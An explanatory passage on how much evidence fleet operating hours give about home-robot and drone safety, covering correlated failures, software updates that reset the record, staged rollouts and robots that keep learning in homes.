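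The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but both the Pendleton crashes of December 2024 and the Tolleson collisions came in pairs. Machines that run the same software can fail together when they meet the same conditions. Ten thousand robots can collect 3 million hours between March and May without encountering a Christmas tree or a floor wet with melted snow. A maker therefore has to count the hours and also show that they cover the conditions the robots are meant to work in.

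### What a new version does to the record

The December 2024 crashes followed a software update, so the hours MK30s had flown on the old software were poor evidence about the new version. Home robots face this problem constantly if their makers update them often. If a maker releases a new policy every 30 days, 10,000 robots accumulate only 1.2 million hours on each version. Even with no failures, those hours support only a claim that the failure rate is at most one per 400,000 hours.

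Operating hours from before an update still provide some evidence of safety if the change is small and the maker can show what it affects. An update to the robot's voice should not affect how it walks. Retraining the walking policy with reinforcement learning, however, can change the network's response in any situation, including those in which the old policy was reliable. The maker can compare the two versions by replaying recorded situations in simulation, but this does not test situations that the robots have not recorded.

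Makers can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a small group of robots first. Five hundred robots working 4 hours a day collect 20,000 hours in ten days. If the new policy fails once in 1,000 hours, the maker should see about 20 failures and can withdraw it. But if it fails once in 100,000 hours, the maker has an 82% chance of seeing none. In the full fleet, that policy would fail about once every two and a half days.

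If the maker leaves a separate safety filter unchanged, more of its operating record still applies, though not all of it. Robots that keep learning individually in their owners' homes are the most difficult case, because each one would gradually become its own version. A single robot working 4 hours a day would need about 2,000 years to collect 3 million hours of operation.
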